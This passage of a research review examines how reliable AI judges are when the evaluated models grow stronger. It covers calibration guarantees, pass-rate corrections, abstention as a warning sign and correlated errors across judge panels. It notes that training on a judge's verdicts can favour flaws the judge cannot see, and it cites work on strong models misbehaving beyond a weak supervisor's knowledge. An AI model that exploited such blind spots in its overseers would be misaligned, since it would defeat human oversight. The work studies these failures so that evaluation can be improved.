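The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Later methods make this assumption or a slightly weaker one called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration and new cases is equally likely. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted pairwise verdicts under exchangeability. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) also requires exchangeability, and adds B/(n + 1) to the error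 estimate, where n is the number of calibration cases and B is the largest possible loss on one case. The added term allows for the worst result on the single new case, but not for new cases that differ in kind from the calibration cases.

Badshah and colleagues show that a bound on the error rate among accepted verdicts also holds for their system's two thresholds together, one before the web search and one after it. The observed error rate stayed at or below the target in all their tests, but the guarantee still depends on the calibration cases being representative.

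Developers often calibrate on outputs from existing models and then evaluate a new one. Jung and colleagues simulated this by splitting ChatArena into a calibration set and a test set with no evaluated models in common. Agreement reached the target of 0.85 in 91.0% of 1,000 runs. Coverage was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% without the change of models.

This is good evidence that the guarantee can still hold when the evaluated models change. However, the researchers split the models at random, not by strength, so the test set was not designed to contain stronger models than the calibration set. The experiment therefore shows little about whether the guarantee holds when a new model is more capable than all the models used for calibration.

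Suppose a judge gives a pass-or-fail verdict on every output and accepts 95% of correct ones. It detects 68% of flawed outputs from the model used for calibration, but only 17% of those from a stronger model. Zhou and colleagues measured these two detection rates for one judge and two evaluated models in mathematics. The judge's error rate is the share of correct outputs times 0.05, plus the share of flawed outputs times the rate at which it misses them, which is 0.32 for the calibration model and 0.83 for the stronger one.

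| Evaluated model | Flawed outputs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Model used for calibration | 30% | 13.1% |
| Stronger model, same problems | 10% | 12.8% |
| Stronger model, harder problems | 30% | 28.4% |

A guarantee of at most 15% errors holds for the stronger model on the same problems because its flaws are rarer, even though the judge misses most of them. The guarantee fails on problems hard enough that the stronger model is wrong as often as the old one was. People tend to give stronger models harder problems, so developers can't rely on rarer flaws to preserve the guarantee.

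### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Sometimes developers don't need a reliable verdict on every case, only an estimate of how often a model is right. They can correct the judge's overall pass rate if they know its two error rates. Write θ for the true share of correct outputs and q for the share that the judge accepts. Sensitivity (sens) is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity (spec) is its detection rate. The judge accepts some outputs rightly and some wrongly, so

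q = θ · sens + (1 − θ) · (1 − spec).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (q + spec − 1) / (sens + spec − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges. They estimate sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set whose human labels they treat as correct. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, they show that the uncorrected pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 0.75 and too low when it is above.

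They also calculate how uncertain the corrected rate is. With n judged outputs, and m₁ correct and m₀ flawed outputs in the calibration set, its variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² · spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² · sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)².

The denominator is the square of Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality defined as sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and flawed outputs equally often. As J falls, the corrected rate quickly becomes very uncertain.

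Lee and colleagues also state that their estimate remains unbiased when the test data differ from the calibration data. As they specify on a conference poster, this holds when the share of correct outputs changes, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The correction therefore works for a stronger model only if that model's flaws are as easy to detect as those in the calibration set.

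The stronger model on harder problems breaks this condition. Its true pass rate θ is 0.70. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95, as assumed, but its specificity has fallen from 0.68 to 0.17. The judge accepts

q = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.83 = 0.914

of the outputs. Using the old specificity, the developers calculate

θ = (0.914 + 0.68 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.68 − 1) = 0.594 / 0.63 = 0.943.

The correction increases the overestimate of the pass rate from 21 percentage points to 24. The confidence interval does not account for this error. With 10,000 judged outputs and 250 calibration cases of each kind, the variance formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.90 to 0.98, far above the true value.

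With the correct specificity of 0.17, the formula returns exactly 0.70. But J is then only 0.12, so an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate changes the result by more than eight points. The developers would need a very large sample to get a useful estimate from this judge.

### Borrowed error rates on real models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when developers estimate a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. Write Δsens and Δspec for the judge's true rates on the new model minus the borrowed ones, and J for the borrowed value. The bias in the corrected pass rate is

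[θ · Δsens − (1 − θ) · Δspec] / J.

In the worked example, Δsens is 0 and Δspec is −0.51, so the bias is 0.30 × 0.51 / 0.63 = 0.243, which is the difference between 0.943 and 0.70.

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on subjects from MMLU-Pro. Qwen represented an existing model with labelled outputs, and Gemma represented a new model without labelled outputs. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, estimated with Mistral Large as the judge.

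| | Mathematics | Biology | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 | +1.2 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 | +9.3 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 | +20.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 | −7.3 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 | +4.4 |

In biology, the correction with borrowed error rates put the better model 33 points behind (95% confidence interval −49.3 to −19.4). A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same kind of error. Across both judges and four subjects (the fourth was law), this correction gave a result further from the truth than the uncorrected verdicts did in all eight comparisons.

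This follows from the formula. When two models share the same assumed error rates, the corrected difference between them is

θ₁ − θ₂ = (q₁ − q₂) / J.

Since J is less than 1 for an imperfect judge, the correction always enlarges the observed difference. It cannot reverse the order of the two models, so if the judge ranks them wrongly, the correction makes the wrong ranking look more decisive.

The biology result, unlike the worked example, arose because Mistral Large was too harsh on the new model, Gemma. It detected similar shares of wrong answers from both models (35% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen), but accepted only 75% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 99% of Qwen's. Some of these rejections may have been fair, because the judge saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient. Rejecting poor reasoning would count as an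 error if the final answer was correct. The two models had similar accuracy, which shows that a judge's error rates can change between models without a large capability gap.

Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before sharing calibration data. A large difference is a clear warning, as it was in biology, but a small one doesn't show that sharing is safe. In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma than on Qwen, and its sensitivity was 5.5 points higher. These changes partly cancel in J, and the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero. They add up in the bias formula, however, because the judge accepted more of Gemma's outputs, both right and wrong. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore safer.

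The PPI++ method did better overall. It starts from the accuracy people measured on a labelled sample of the model's own outputs, then adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled outputs. It gives those verdicts less weight when the judge is worse, and relies on the human labels alone when the judge is useless. The version in the table used the same total number of labels as the borrowed correction, divided between the two models. It identified the better model in biology but overestimated the difference, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points that excludes the true value.

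### Labels from the new model

Other papers also focus on the evaluated model's own outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls it a "fundamental requirement" that a calibration learned on one model's outputs be correct on average for another's, and allows an audit to verify this. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), Shen, Balashankar and colleagues estimate a judge's error rates from labelled outputs of the model they are evaluating. They leave to future work whether these rates transfer between tasks. They also prove that if developers fix the assumed error rates at slightly wrong values, more data reduces the variance of the estimate but does not remove its bias.

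In their analysis, when only 10% of a strong model's outputs are flawed, a small error in the assumed rate of wrong rejections causes nine times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed detection rate. If the stronger model in the worked example had a true pass rate of 0.90, the outdated specificity would raise the corrected estimate to 0.981, a bias of 8 points instead of 24. The estimate would be less misleading, but the judge would still accept 83% of the flawed outputs.

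*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibrated confidence on a new task when developers have labelled cases from an old task but only the inputs and the judge's scores from the new one. For any method, there are two possible tasks that look the same in the unlabelled data, and the method has a calibration error of at least 0.25 on one or both of them. For example, suppose that all cases have the same score, and that outputs are correct 75% of the time in one task and 25% in the other. Any single confidence value differs from at least one of these accuracies by 0.25 or more.

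They also tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarisation. All the judges except Claude Sonnet 4.5 were small open models. The harm rate, a measure of how often recalibration backfires, was 0.34 for a calibration carried over from another task and 0.09 for a simpler calibration fitted to 16 labelled cases from the new task. These experiments don't show how many labels a new model would require, because they changed the task and not the strength of the evaluated model, and because the two calibrations used different formulas.

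A small sample would be enough to detect a fall in specificity as large as the one in the worked example. If experts label 50 random outputs from the new model, about 15 will be flawed. A judge with a specificity of 0.68 should reject about 10 of these, while one with a specificity of 0.17 will reject two or three. Smaller changes are much harder to confirm. To detect a fall from 0.68 to 0.60 reliably, the experts would need to find almost 300 flawed outputs, which means labelling about 900 in total.

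## Whether abstention rises as the evaluated model outgrows the judge

Expert labels for every new model are expensive, so developers would benefit from a warning sign that doesn't need them. The judge's abstention rate is an obvious candidate. If a judge abstains on cases beyond its competence, it should abstain more often as the evaluated model outgrows it. A developer who saw the rate rise after a model upgrade could replace the judge before relying on its verdicts.

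Some evidence suggests that abstention does rise. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that the commercial judging service JEV was right on 92.5% of answer pairs from RewardBench, and its confidence fell below 0.9 on 370 of 1,500 pairs (25%). On the harder JudgeBench, it was right on only 78.6%, and its confidence fell below 0.9 on 227 of 350 pairs (65%). If verdicts below 0.9 count as abstentions, JEV abstained more often on the harder benchmark, but not enough to keep its remaining verdicts as reliable. Their error rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

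However, the two benchmarks differ mainly in their tasks. The comparison shows that a judge can abstain more on problems it finds hard, but not that it abstains more because the evaluated model has become more capable.

### What the abstention rate measures

Let P(z) be the share of outputs with representation z, a(z) the probability that the judge abstains on them, and e(z) the share of its verdicts on them that are wrong. Then

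abstention rate = Σ P(z) · a(z)

selective risk = Σ P(z) · [1 − a(z)] · e(z) / Σ P(z) · [1 − a(z)].

The error shares e(z) appear only in the second formula. So if a new model's outputs have the same mix of representations as the old model's but contain more hidden flaws, selective risk rises while the abstention rate stays the same.

In practice, the mix usually changes too. Population B consists of 1,000 outputs from a stronger model working on harder tasks. The same judge assesses them, with the same confidence for each group and the same 0.90 threshold as in population A.

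| Group | Outputs | Flawed | Verdict | Confidence | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look clean | 900 | 180 | sound | 0.95 | 180 |
| Visibly flawed | 20 | 20 | flawed | 1.00 | 0 |
| Puzzling | 80 | 32 | sound | 0.60 | 32 |

The judge abstains on the 80 puzzling outputs and gives a verdict on the other 920, of which 180 are wrong.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 21.5% | 23.2% |
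| Abstention rate | 20% | 8% |
| Average confidence | 0.885 | 0.923 |
| Verdicts of "sound" among those given | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Flawed outputs confidently accepted | 16% | 78% |
| Selective risk | 4.4% | 19.6% |

The two models produce flawed outputs about equally often, but most of the stronger model's flawed outputs look clean. The judge abstains less than half as often on the stronger model's outputs as on the weaker model's, and makes about five times as many confident errors.

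Until somebody labels the outputs, the developers see only that abstention has fallen, confidence has risen and more outputs pass. They would see the same three figures after a real improvement in which 45 of the 900 clean-looking outputs were flawed instead of 180, although selective risk would then be only 4.9%.

### When the rate rises, stays flat or falls

With a fixed judge and threshold, the abstention rate changes only if the share of puzzling outputs changes. A more capable model can raise or lower that share.

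Abstention can rise if the stronger model uses methods the judge has rarely encountered, or reaches answers that contradict the judge's own attempt. If the model solves a problem that the judge gets wrong, the mismatch may make the judge less confident. But the judge may also confidently reject the correct answer, which adds a wrong verdict and leaves the abstention rate unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues' data show no sign that judges disagree more with correct answers from stronger models. However, the researchers measured acceptance only on problems that every evaluated model had solved at least once. This excludes problems that only the strongest models can solve, where such disagreement is most likely.

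The abstention rate can stay flat if the outputs look ordinary to the judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested whether three judges could detect invented claims in general answers without a source text. Their verdicts matched human labels on only 53.5–56.0% of 200 answers, hardly better than guessing, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. Judges this confident would rarely abstain at any moderate threshold, however far the task exceeded their competence.

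A judge may also hardly ever abstain. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI judges an "abstain" label. The judges assessed answers to 3,800 medical questions from five models, whose accuracy ranged from 17.8% to 66.0%. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never used the label in 19,000 assessments each, so their abstention rate was zero for both the weakest and the strongest model. On a core set of 200 questions, they disagreed with the consensus of ten physicians on 12.2% and 15.5% of the answers, respectively. These judges had to choose to abstain, and a threshold on a confidence score might have produced more abstentions.

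The abstention rate can fall as models get stronger, because they make fewer of the surface errors that used to lead the judge to abstain. The RM-Bench benchmark isolates the effect of polish by keeping the content of answers fixed and varying how elaborately they are written. Among pairs it judged with a confidence of at least 0.9, JEV was wrong on 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the worse answer was.

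Polish does not always lower abstention, though. A judge may confidently reject an output because of an obvious contradiction, but confidently accept a fluent version of the same mistake. It abstains in neither case, so its detection rate can fall sharply without any change in its abstention rate. In population B, the fall in abstention comes entirely from the puzzling group, which shrinks from 200 outputs to 80.

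### Harder tasks without a capability gap

Abstention can also rise when the evaluated model has not outgrown the judge. The physicians in the medical study could abstain too, and their median abstention rate rose from 2.68% on the easiest questions to 13.74% on the hardest. The evaluated models did worse on the hardest questions, with the most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Flash, falling from 75.9% correct to 47.3%. The physicians were told to abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and whether they had it depends largely on the question. Some of the rise may come from how difficulty was measured, because the same physicians rated it.

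If a system compares answers in pairs and treats ties as abstentions, the abstention rate can also rise because a new model's answers resemble one another more closely, even if the model is no more capable. Some systems show the judge each pair twice, in both orders, and record a tie if its preference flips. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports tie rates from about 24% to over 45% for judges that compared the relevance of two passages, with more ties when the passages were closer in quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a small pilot in which GPT-4.1-mini compared several answers that one model had written to the same prompt, and the tie rate was 69.4%.

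Offering the option to abstain can itself cause abstentions. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), GPT-5.4-nano solved 61.9% of a set of formal deduction problems when it had to answer, but replied "Unknown" to 69.4% of the answerable problems when it had that option. The two shares add up to 131%, so the model must have declined at least 31% of the problems despite having solved them before. Three frontier models also abstained more on these multi-step deductions (38.6–69.4%) than on logic problems in ordinary language (15.4–22.2%). The models were answering questions, not judging, but a judge with an "abstain" option might behave similarly.

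Developers can separate the effect of the tasks from that of the model by running the old model on the new tasks. If the judge abstains just as often on the old model's outputs, the tasks explain the rise. Any remaining difference between the two models may not reflect capability, because coverage also fell when Jung and colleagues changed the evaluated models without regard to strength.

### Outputs selected for the judge's approval

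Developers often select outputs that a judge approves, either by discarding the ones it rejects or by training the evaluated model on its verdicts. This changes which flaws remain. If flaws of type k occur in a share fₖ of outputs and the judge detects them at rate tₖ, their share after filtering is proportional to

fₖ · (1 − tₖ).

Suppose 1,000 outputs include 100 with a flaw the judge detects 90% of the time, 100 with a flaw it detects 10% of the time, and 800 sound ones, all of which it accepts. Filtering leaves 10 outputs with the first flaw and 90 with the second. The filter is useful because it reduces the share of flawed outputs from 20% to 11%. But the judge detected half of the original flaws, and it would detect only 18% of those that remain.

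Strict filtering of population A keeps the 700 clean-looking outputs and discards the rest. The share of flawed outputs falls from 21.5% to 5%, and the abstention rate falls from 20% to zero. The remaining outputs are better on average, but 35 of them have flaws the judge cannot detect.

The judge approves clean-looking outputs equally whether they are sound or flawed, so filtering cannot raise their flaw rate above 5%, but training can, by changing how the model produces them. If an output with a hidden flaw earns the same reward as a sound one and is easier to produce, training may make such outputs more common. Harder tasks increase this risk, because sound solutions become rarer while ones that only look sound may still be easy to write. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* that strong models may misbehave in areas their weaker supervisor does not know,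 and more so as the capability gap grows.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A search found no study that kept the judge, tasks and threshold fixed and compared abstention across evaluated models of increasing strength. In the closest study, by Badshah and colleagues, four small judges assessed answers by Qwen3-8B and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B. The table shows coverage before any web search, with an error limit of 20%. In each cell, the first figure is for Qwen3-8B's answers and the second for Llama-3.1-70B's.

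| Judge | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% → 67% | 1% → 7% | 4% → 5% | 0% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 82% | 7% → 22% | 3% → 8% | 5% → 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% → 84% | 14% → 12% | 15% → 15% | 35% → 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 48% | 22% → 2% | 21% → 12% | 40% → 2% |

The two smaller Qwen judges abstained less on the stronger model's answers on all four question sets, while the Llama judge abstained more on all four. With web search included, coverage was lower for the stronger model in most combinations of judge and question set, but it was still higher for Qwen3-4B on three of the four sets.

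These results don't settle the question, because the researchers used labelled answers to choose new thresholds for each pair of judge and evaluated model. The figures therefore show how many cases a judge can answer within an error limit, not how often it would abstain at a fixed threshold. The two evaluated models also come from different families, which may matter as much as their difference in strength.

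Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied the effect of stronger evaluated models more directly, but they measured the judges' accuracy, not abstention. They trained judges on answers from weaker models, then tested them on answers from stronger ones. On olympiad-style mathematics, accuracy fell with every base model and training method the researchers tried.

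The experiment by Zhou and colleagues already has fixed problems with known answers and 15 evaluated models of varying strength. To test whether the judge abstains more as the evaluated models get stronger, researchers would have to add a confidence score and an abstention threshold. They would set the threshold using labelled outputs from the weakest model and keep it fixed for the others. They would then compare the judge's abstention rate with its actual selective risk for each evaluated model.

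| Abstention as models get stronger | Selective risk rises | Selective risk stays flat or falls |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | The warning works | False alarm |
| Stays flat | Errors increase without warning | No warning needed |
| Falls | False reassurance, as in population B | Real improvement |

Under the hopeful claim, abstention rises whenever selective risk does. If even one judge's risk rose while its abstention stayed flat or fell, that would show that abstention is an unreliable warning, although it might still work for other judges.

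The design needs several controls. Stronger models make fewer errors on the same tasks, so selective risk could fall even if their flaws became harder to detect. Researchers should therefore report abstention and detection on a second sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model. Giving every model a separate set of harder tasks would show how much of any change comes from the tasks. To test the effect of selection, researchers could run the judge on each model's outputs before and after filtering them by the judge's verdicts.

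The evaluated models should include several from each family, with different strengths. In the medical study by Philipp and colleagues, four of the five judges that assessed their own answers rated them 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other families did. A judge might also abstain less on answers from its own family, which would distort the comparison if the strongest model belonged to that family.

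More than one confidence score is also necessary, because a warning that works with one score could fail with another. On JudgeBench, Radharapu and colleagues found that confidence measured by agreement across repeated samples was too high for Llama judges but too low for two 32-billion-parameter Qwen judges, while the confidence that judges stated was generally too high.

The medical study's data may already contain a first result. Its two weakest judges, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, abstained in 6.41% and 4.23% of cases. The best evaluated model was more than three times as accurate on the questions as either of them. The paper does not break down their abstentions by evaluated model, but the study's materials include the judges' outputs, so the abstention rates for each model could be compared.

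### What a change in the rate supports

The bound from the representation argument also applies to outputs from an old and a new model. If abstention falls from 20% to 8%, the total variation distance between the judge's representations of the two sets of outputs is at least 0.12, apart from sampling error. For a 20% rate measured on 1,000 outputs, that error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. A clear rise or fall in abstention is evidence that the judge represents the new outputs differently, and that the labelled cases used to set its threshold may be out of date.

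A rising abstention rate means the judge is uncertain about more outputs and reviewers will have more work. It justifies checking whether the evaluated model has outgrown the judge, but harder tasks, closer comparisons or an unfamiliar style could also cause it. It also doesn't show that abstention catches all the additional errors, as JEV's results on JudgeBench illustrate.

A flat abstention rate supports no conclusion about errors. The outputs may be unchanged, they may contain more flaws that the judge doesn't represent, or some may have become harder for the judge to assess while others became easier.

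A falling abstention rate means that fewer outputs puzzle the judge, which is as consistent with hidden flaws as with better work. Developers should not reduce human review because the rate falls, and an alarm that responds only to rising abstention would miss population B. Having experts label 50 randomly chosen clean-looking outputs would probably reveal the problem, since about 10 would be flawed in population B, compared with two or three in population A.

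## Whether a second AI judge catches what the first one misses

Expert labels cost far more than another AI verdict, so developers often try to catch a judge's errors by adding a second judge. In a cascade, the first judge passes a case to the second only when its confidence is low. In a panel, several judges assess every output and the system combines their verdicts.

A cascade can't correct the first judge's confident errors, because no other judge reviews those cases. The 35 confident errors in population A would remain even if the second judge were perfect. A panel re-examines confident verdicts, but it helps only if some members detect flaws that others miss.

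### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of flaws. If the second judge repeats 90% of the first one's misses, both miss 0.20 × 0.90 = 18%. The second judge catches 80% of flaws in either case, so a developer cannot find out which figure applies by testing each judge separately.

For two judges with the same miss rate m and a correlation ρ between their misses,

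share of flaws that both miss = m² + ρ · m(1 − m).

With m = 0.20, a joint miss rate of 18% corresponds to a correlation of 0.875.

These figures apply only if the system rejects every output that either judge rejects. That rule also increases false alarms: if each judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs, two independent judges together reject almost 10%. A majority vote avoids this increase but loses much of the improvement in catching flaws. If three independent judges each miss 20% of flaws, 0.8% get past all three, but 10.4% get past a majority. If all three miss exactly the same flaws, 20% get through under either rule.

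The representation argument applies to a panel too: if none of its members represents a flaw, no voting rule can help.

### Two classifiers and three language models

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether judges with very different designs err in different places. Two of their judges, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, work like classifiers, returning a probability for each permitted answer and writing no text. The other three, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, are language models that reason before they answer. All five judged the same 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion, and the researchers compared the verdicts with human labels. The outputs included chemistry answers, health advice, learner essays and dialogue. Two of the nine datasets had yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven mostly used ordered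 levels, such as a 1-to-5 scale.

From each of those seven datasets, the researchers took each classifier's 12 most confident errors, or 84 per classifier. They then counted how many of the 252 language-model verdicts on these errors gave the same wrong answer.

Language models can agree on a wrong answer just because they all tend to rate a criterion low. To account for this, the researchers calculated how often each model gave that wrong answer on other outputs with the same criterion and human label. This is the rate they would expect if the errors were otherwise independent.

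| | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors repeated by the language models | 96.0% | 86.5% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 50.3% | 47.9% |
| Repeated by more expensive models from the same vendors | 94.8% | 79.8% |
| Expected for the more expensive models | 52.0% | 47.8% |

The language models still repeated about 97% of Jev's errors when they were set to higher reasoning effort or shown all the criteria at once.

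The one exception for the Decider was a set of essays by English learners, where the language models repeated its confident errors slightly less often than expected. But all 36 of their verdicts on those errors were wrong, and 20 were further from the human label than the Decider's own answer.

The language models were most likely to repeat Jev's errors when Jev was most confident. They repeated 58–68% of all its errors, depending on the dataset, but 81–93% of those it made with a confidence of at least 0.75. A developer who measures only the overall rate will therefore underestimate how often a second judge repeats the first one's confident errors.

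### What the cascades gained

Rao and Callison-Burch used the recorded verdicts to simulate cascades with a classifier first and a language model second. The two judges' accuracies on the cases that the first judge keeps determine the result:

cascade accuracy − second judge's accuracy = share kept × (first judge's accuracy on kept cases − second judge's accuracy on kept cases).

On a set of AI assistants' replies, for example, the best cascade kept 193 of Jev's 352 verdicts and sent the rest to Gemini. Among those 193, Jev was right and Gemini wrong on 14, and Gemini was right and Jev wrong on 12. The cascade therefore got two more verdicts right than Gemini would have by judging all 352, a gain of 0.6 percentage points.

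With the three cheaper language models as second judges, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with ideal thresholds chosen using the correct answers. When the researchers chose thresholds on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the cascades that started with Jev did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine datasets in the main experiment. With more expensive second judges, no cascade beat the best single judge of either price class by more than 1.7 points.

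In the Decider's cascades, passing cases to a language model could add little on six datasets, because the Decider was already the best single judge on them or tied for best.

On most datasets, a cascade that started with either classifier came close to the accuracy of the best language model for less than half the cost. The savings are a good reason to use a cascade, but they are unrelated to whether it finds confident errors.

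No panel of judges was significantly more accurate than its best member. The panels used the middle rating of the three language models, or the majority verdict on yes-or-no criteria, and some added the classifier as a fourth member. The middle rating of the three language models matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 confident errors, and the Decider's on 73 of its 84.

### Errors that may belong to the labels

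In this experiment, an "error" is a judgment that differs from the human label, and some of the labels are doubtful. In six of the seven datasets with ordered levels, several people had rated each output. In those six, the raters were unanimous on only 10 of the 72 outputs where Jev made a confident error, and on 5 of those where the Decider did. On the rest, the judges may have agreed on a reading that some of the human raters shared.

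The human raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Pupils in grades 8 to 12 wrote the learner essays, and trained raters scored them, probably by comparing them with other learners. The AI judges saw only the written levels, the highest of which called for "native-like facility". Jev and the three language models rated the essays far too low. Adding one level to all their ratings would have raised their accuracy from 13–30% to 47–60%. For comparison, the two human raters agreed 51% of the time.

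In a few cases, the judges seem right and the label seems wrong. Two of three raters gave the top rating for factual accuracy to an answer claiming that an SD card needs no power supply, while Jev and all three language models rated it only partially accurate. In another dataset, raters judged whether a reply made good use of a given fact. No fact had been supplied for 18 of the replies, but the raters marked all 18 as using one well.

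*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports an extreme form of the same problem. On seven MMLU-Pro questions, at least 36 of 37 language models chose the same answer, which the answer key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key itself was wrong or more than one option was correct.

These problems probably inflate the 96.0%, but they don't account for all of it. The expected rate already allows for judges that share a habit of rating low. The health dataset is also a cleaner test because its physician labellers agreed unanimously on 11 of the 12 confident errors sampled for Jev and on all 12 for the Decider. The language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected if their errors were independent. They repeated the Decider's answer in 16, compared with about 9 expected. The excess therefore remains when the labels are good, although it is much smaller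 for the Decider and the samples are tiny.

### Errors grow more alike as models improve

Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, which makes it hard to compare how alike their errors are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure that corrects for this. For two models answering multiple-choice questions, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities they assign to the correct option, and let k be the number of options. If the models were otherwise independent, they would agree with probability

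expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

The first term covers questions on which both are right, and the second covers questions on which both happen to pick the same wrong option. The similarity is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most that is possible:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models choose the same option on 90% of four-option questions. If each is right 90% of the time, their expected agreement is 81.3% and their similarity is 0.46. If each is right 50% of the time, their expected agreement is 33.3% and their similarity is 0.85. The similarity measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the probabilities the models assign to every option where available.

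Goel and colleagues measured similarity among 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy. Harder questions raised it only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to be the main explanation for this trend.

The same paper also had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models without a reference solution. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. If every judge on a panel resembles the evaluated model, they may all accept its characteristic mistakes.

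Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Whatever the baseline, agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between accurate models, even those from different developers.

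Kim and colleagues also used each model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

Both papers tested multiple-choice answers by models that are now old, and neither establishes why the errors converge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a more recent test on actual judging tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers with 91–93% accuracy on 400 pairs from RewardBench, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation and an error rate of 8%, the formula for shared misses predicts that two judges will both be wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.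 The measured joint error rate was 7.7 times the independent rate, close to the formula's prediction.

### When a different judge helps

Some mixtures of judges do contain more independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ,

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Three frontier judges from different developers were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Six frontier judges, including three Gemini models, were equivalent to 1.9. Adding five small open-weight judges, whose errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the frontier judges (0.07), raised this to 3.8. It also raised majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on RewardBench and from 67.3% to 71.3% on a set of safety comparisons.

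However, independence helps little unless the judges are also accurate. A judge that guesses at random also makes errors that are uncorrelated with any other judge's, and the small judges were right on only about two thirds of the pairs. On RewardBench, the three frontier judges from different developers together reached 93.3%, more than the panel of eleven.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families and found that together they amounted to only about two independent votes. On three of four datasets, the best single judge clearly beat the panel, and on the fourth they were practically tied. Kohli contrasts this with earlier work by Verga and others (2024), in which panels of smaller, varied models did better than a single large judge. Kohli considers the results compatible because the earlier work compared panels with an average judge, not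 the best one. A developer without labels doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel can still be a sensible way to avoid relying on a bad one.

Judges from different developers can still make correlated errors. In Kohli's main experiment, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different families. A better test of a second judge is to collect expert-labeled cases where the first judge was confident but wrong, and count how many of those errors the second judge catches.

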